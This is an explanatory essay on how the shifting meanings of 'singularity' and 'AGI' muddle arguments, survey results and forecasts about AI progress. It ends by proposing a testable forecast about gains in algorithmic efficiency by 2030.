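The argument fails because "singularity" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 follows from the first two steps if the word means accelerating change, but step 4 is plausible only if it means an intelligence explosion. If one replaces the word with its definition each time, the argument goes from "progress is speeding up" to "once machines design their own successors, people cannot steer events", with nothing to connect the two.

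Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse by arguing that because nothing physical can become infinite, nobody needs to prepare for machines more intelligent than people.

The meanings have something in common, as Yudkowsky argued, so evidence for a singularity in one sense can lend some support to a singularity in another. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion this decade a 10 percent chance, and thinks that a speed-up like the one in step 1 is twice as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't. Observing the speed-up should raise their estimate to about 18 percent, not to certainty as in the argument above.

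Eliot counts human-level AI as the singularity, even without superintelligence, because people could copy such an AI all over the world and its effects might then be as large as those of a superintelligence. Giving a reason is better than changing the word's meaning without saying so, because readers can question the reason. More copies do not necessarily add up to a better mind. For example, in 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess over the Internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move.

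### Claims that cannot fail

When Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity", he did not say what would show him wrong. If progress slowed next year, he could say that the singularity was still in its early stages. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific claim has to rule something out, and Musk's claim rules out almost nothing. Von Foerster's equation was wrong but much more useful, because it predicted a population for every year and anyone could see when the real population fell below the prediction.

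Denials can have the same fault. Marcus doubts that our descendants will think of any single moment as the singularity, and nobody alive can check that. But he has also made a bet about ten specific tasks, and he could lose it. Son's predictions are harder to assess because he changed the level of intelligence he was predicting along with the dates.

A definition with no threshold leaves room for disagreement. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 3.9 percent (four people) thought it impossible.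 All of them had the same definition and could use the same AI systems. They may have disagreed about what those systems can do or about how wide "a wide range" has to be, but the results don't show which.

### How wording moves forecasts

The best evidence that wording matters comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

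Two groups, chosen at random, answered similar questions. One group of 1,714 estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, of 774, estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both were told to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

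Each person paired three years with probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 percent in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

On a literal reading, the second date cannot be later than the first, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do all the tasks in any occupation. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) call the gap surprising and do not claim to know its cause.

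Several things could explain the difference between the answers to the two questions. Before the question about all occupations, people had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs may make full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about "occupations", or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

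The gap appears in every round of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported it from the first round, in 2016. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports them.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
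| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest round of the AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 10 percent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the places the survey samples from.

The format of a question also affects the answers, even when the meaning stays the same. In 2023 half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. For tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50 percent after 34 years and the second group's after 17.

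A large change in meaning, on the other hand, may have little effect on forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked about machines able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This should be much easier than doing every task, but the forecast probability reached 50 percent in 2060, about the same year as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which asked about every task. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it suggests that many people respond to a general impression of "human-level AI" and pay little attention to the definition.

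AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the press has reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more often than the later one, for occupations, and proposes a single estimate that combines them. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* has only the earlier date in its headline. The same survey would have supported a headline saying that experts expect some human jobs to last until 2116. A combined estimate would make selective quotation harder, but it would also average the answers of people who may have imagined different events.

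Answers about danger depend just as much on how the question is asked. In the 2024 round, researchers gave human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power an average probability of 18 percent. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. A headline writer could use either result, but the two are compatible, since a person can take a risk seriously and worry more about something else.

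Sometimes the error is in how a forecast is reported. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a panel called LEAP, whose members include AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In one survey, the institute asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario was the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23 percent, which the institute at first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Someone who sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose that scenario would answer 23 percent. But someone who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 would give the same answer, and may think that rapid progress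 has almost no chance.

Metaculus reduces vagueness by listing tests. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a modest Turing test, solve word puzzles that depend on common sense, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. Its question about the first "general" AI requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

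Forecasters have put the weaker milestone several years before the stronger one. The October 2032 date often cited as Metaculus's forecast for AGI is for the stronger milestone, so it is partly a forecast about robots. A machine that could do the work of every scientist but no physical tasks would not meet it. Precise tests make a forecast easy to score, but they may measure something other than what people care about.

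AI Impacts has also surveyed people about the intelligence explosion. Respondents read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. They then rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was about even (41 to 60 percent).

Between the first and last of these surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 14 years earlier, so researchers seem to have changed their minds more about when such machines will arrive than about what would follow. But their answers about what would follow could have shifted by nearly 20 points and stayed within the same band. "Broadly correct" is also vague, because a person who accepts the feedback loop but expects it to take ten years could reasonably answer either way.

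### Planning for what nobody can foresee

Vinge thought that a singularity would make long-term planning impractical almost by definition. If nothing after a certain date is foreseeable, there is no reason to prefer one plan for that period over another.

This reasoning fails unless the singularity is certain. Suppose a 30-year-old thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will transform the economy before she retires, and assumes that her savings would then make no difference. She still needs a pension in the other 80 percent of cases. That possibility lowers the expected benefit of saving by a fifth, which might justify saving a little less but not stopping altogether.

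Fisher and Severini argue that believing the singularity is inevitable puts pressure on people to get there first. If a government is certain that someone will build superintelligence, slowing down seems only to give a rival the advantage, so the forecast can help to bring about the race it predicts.

Some of the people who take an intelligence explosion most seriously are planning for it. In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade. They recommend starting early on problems such as new weapons and the concentration of power, because there may be little time once the change begins. "What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?" (2026) argues that AI research may be automated before most other work, since it is mainly digital,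 has clear measures of success and matters greatly to the companies that would automate it. The paper says people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years, but acknowledges that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the main case for slower change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades as well, and they favour making society more resilient over restricting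 who can have powerful models.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the planners partly about words. They count electricity as a "normal" technology, so calling AI "normal" does not mean that its effects will be small. A change as large as the Industrial Revolution, spread over fifty years, could be both "normal" in their sense and "transformative" in Karnofsky's.

| Question | Words or facts? | What would help to settle it |
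|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology? | Mostly words | Stating how large and how fast a change can be and still count as normal |
| Can there be a superintelligence? | Partly words | Naming the tasks, since Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence lies on one scale |
| Will AI research keep speeding up by itself? | Facts | Records of laboratories' progress, staff and chips |
| How fast will businesses adopt AI? | Facts | The share of working hours in which people use it |
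| Should governments restrict the strongest models? | Facts and values | Evidence about how much warning there would be, and agreement on how much risk is acceptable |

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. Once they had settled the wording, they still disagreed mainly about when, or whether, such systems would arrive.

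Research could also speed up while adoption stayed slow. A laboratory might automate its own research in 2029 while hospitals were still deciding how to use the previous year's models. The two sides would then disagree about whether the new systems could have large effects before hospitals, courts and ministries changed.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American adults and Anthropic staff, suggests that beliefs about capability account for much of the disagreement. Among the adults, 39 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their present work, compared with 5 percent of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link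 was about equally strong. The groups seem to differ more about what AI will be able to do than about how a given level of capability would affect jobs.

The share of working hours in which people use generative AI is a good test of the slow-adoption view. Portfolio reports that LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10 percent. Someone who expects slow diffusion can give a lower number, and in 2030 everyone can compare the estimates with the result.

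### Who gains from a loose term

A chief executive who announces the singularity gets headlines and suffers little if nobody can show that the claim was false. Marcus writes that making outlandish claims is practically part of the job. Investors may also pay more for a share of something that sounds like a turning point in history.

People who warn about AI can have an interest too. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who accuses some of them of being "self-interested opportunists", company heads who would profit from rules that kept new competitors out. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he would profit from lighter rules. Critics who think the idea is hype also benefit from it, because a loose claim by a famous person is easy to attack and the attack attracts newsletter readers and book buyers. Marcus published his reply in his own newsletter, under a headline that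 named both Altman and Musk.

None of this shows who is right. Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in rapid progress, but they also use the strongest models every day, so their forecasts could reflect either that interest or what they know. It is more useful to ask what a speaker would lose by being wrong. Marcus and Kurzweil both have something to lose because they made bets on their forecasts, Kurzweil's with Kapor.

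When a large sum depends on a term, the people involved usually define it. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, the two companies' rights would change once AGI arrived. According to press reports in 2024, they had defined AGI as systems that could earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to audit but has little to do with intelligence. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

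### The case for keeping the word

A broad word can be useful while a subject is still unclear. Biologists talked about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and the loose term let them work on the same problem in different ways. "Singularity" likewise groups faster research, superhuman machines and the difficulty of foreseeing what those machines would do. Someone who studied only one of these might miss how it affects the others. But biologists had breeding experiments that could prove them wrong, and there are few such tests for claims about the singularity.

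The word also reaches people who would never read a paper about algorithmic efficiency. It is short and memorable, and it conveys that the change might be very large. But a clearer word can do this too. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, without mentioning a singularity. Fisher and Severini note that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded in less than two weeks with proposals for governing AI.

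Replacing "singularity" with "AGI" would not solve the problem, because "AGI" also has several definitions. "Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, examines nine of them and proposes grading AI systems by how general their abilities are and by how many skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system matches at least half of skilled adults, and an "expert" one at least 90 percent. This makes AGI a matter of degree, but someone still has to choose the tasks used to grade the systems.

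In a 2025 paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal, partly because the term creates an "illusion of consensus", in which researchers appear to want the same thing but want different things. They recommend stating more specific goals. This advice also applies to "singularity", which has even more meanings.

In a 2022 study, Markus Langer and colleagues described the same automated decision systems to people using different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The choice of term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. A dramatic word used to attract the public's attention may therefore also influence its judgement.

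A reasonable compromise is to use "singularity" to introduce the subject and a more exact term for important claims. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress that policymakers often treat talk of AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large companies pursue AGI as a serious goal. Policymakers are more likely to take a claim seriously if they can check it.

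### Rewriting a forecast

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came after 2030. He meant both superhuman minds and runaway self-improvement, which need separate tests. Runaway self-improvement is easier to measure because it should affect the pace of AI research.

A suitable quantity is the algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues used, measured on a fixed set of tests. It rises when developers find better methods, but not when they only buy more chips.

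One possible threshold, from AI Impacts' question about the intelligence explosion, is progress ten times as fast as before. This sounds precise but depends heavily on the present pace, which nobody knows well. Estimates range from a threefold to a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. If the gain is threefold, ten times that pace would multiply efficiency by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in a year, and a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1,700 a year later. If the gain is already tenfold, the same threshold means a factor of 10 billion.

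A fixed factor avoids this. A hundredfold gain in a year would be about four times the present pace on the lower estimate and twice the present pace on the higher one. The forecast should also limit how much of the gain can come from extra people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort now triples each year, so this can be the limit. The rewritten forecast is:

*By 31 December 2030, there will be a period of twelve months in which the computing power required to train a model to the same score on the same tests falls at least a hundredfold, while the developer's total research effort no more than triples.*

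An outside organisation would have to choose the tests in advance, keep the questions secret and have access to the developer's records. A forecaster who shares Vinge's view might then put the probability at 40 percent, and one who agrees with Thorstad might put it at 2 percent. If the largest gain in any twelve months up to the end of 2030 is only twentyfold, the forecast will have failed, even if AI has by then transformed mathematics and office work.
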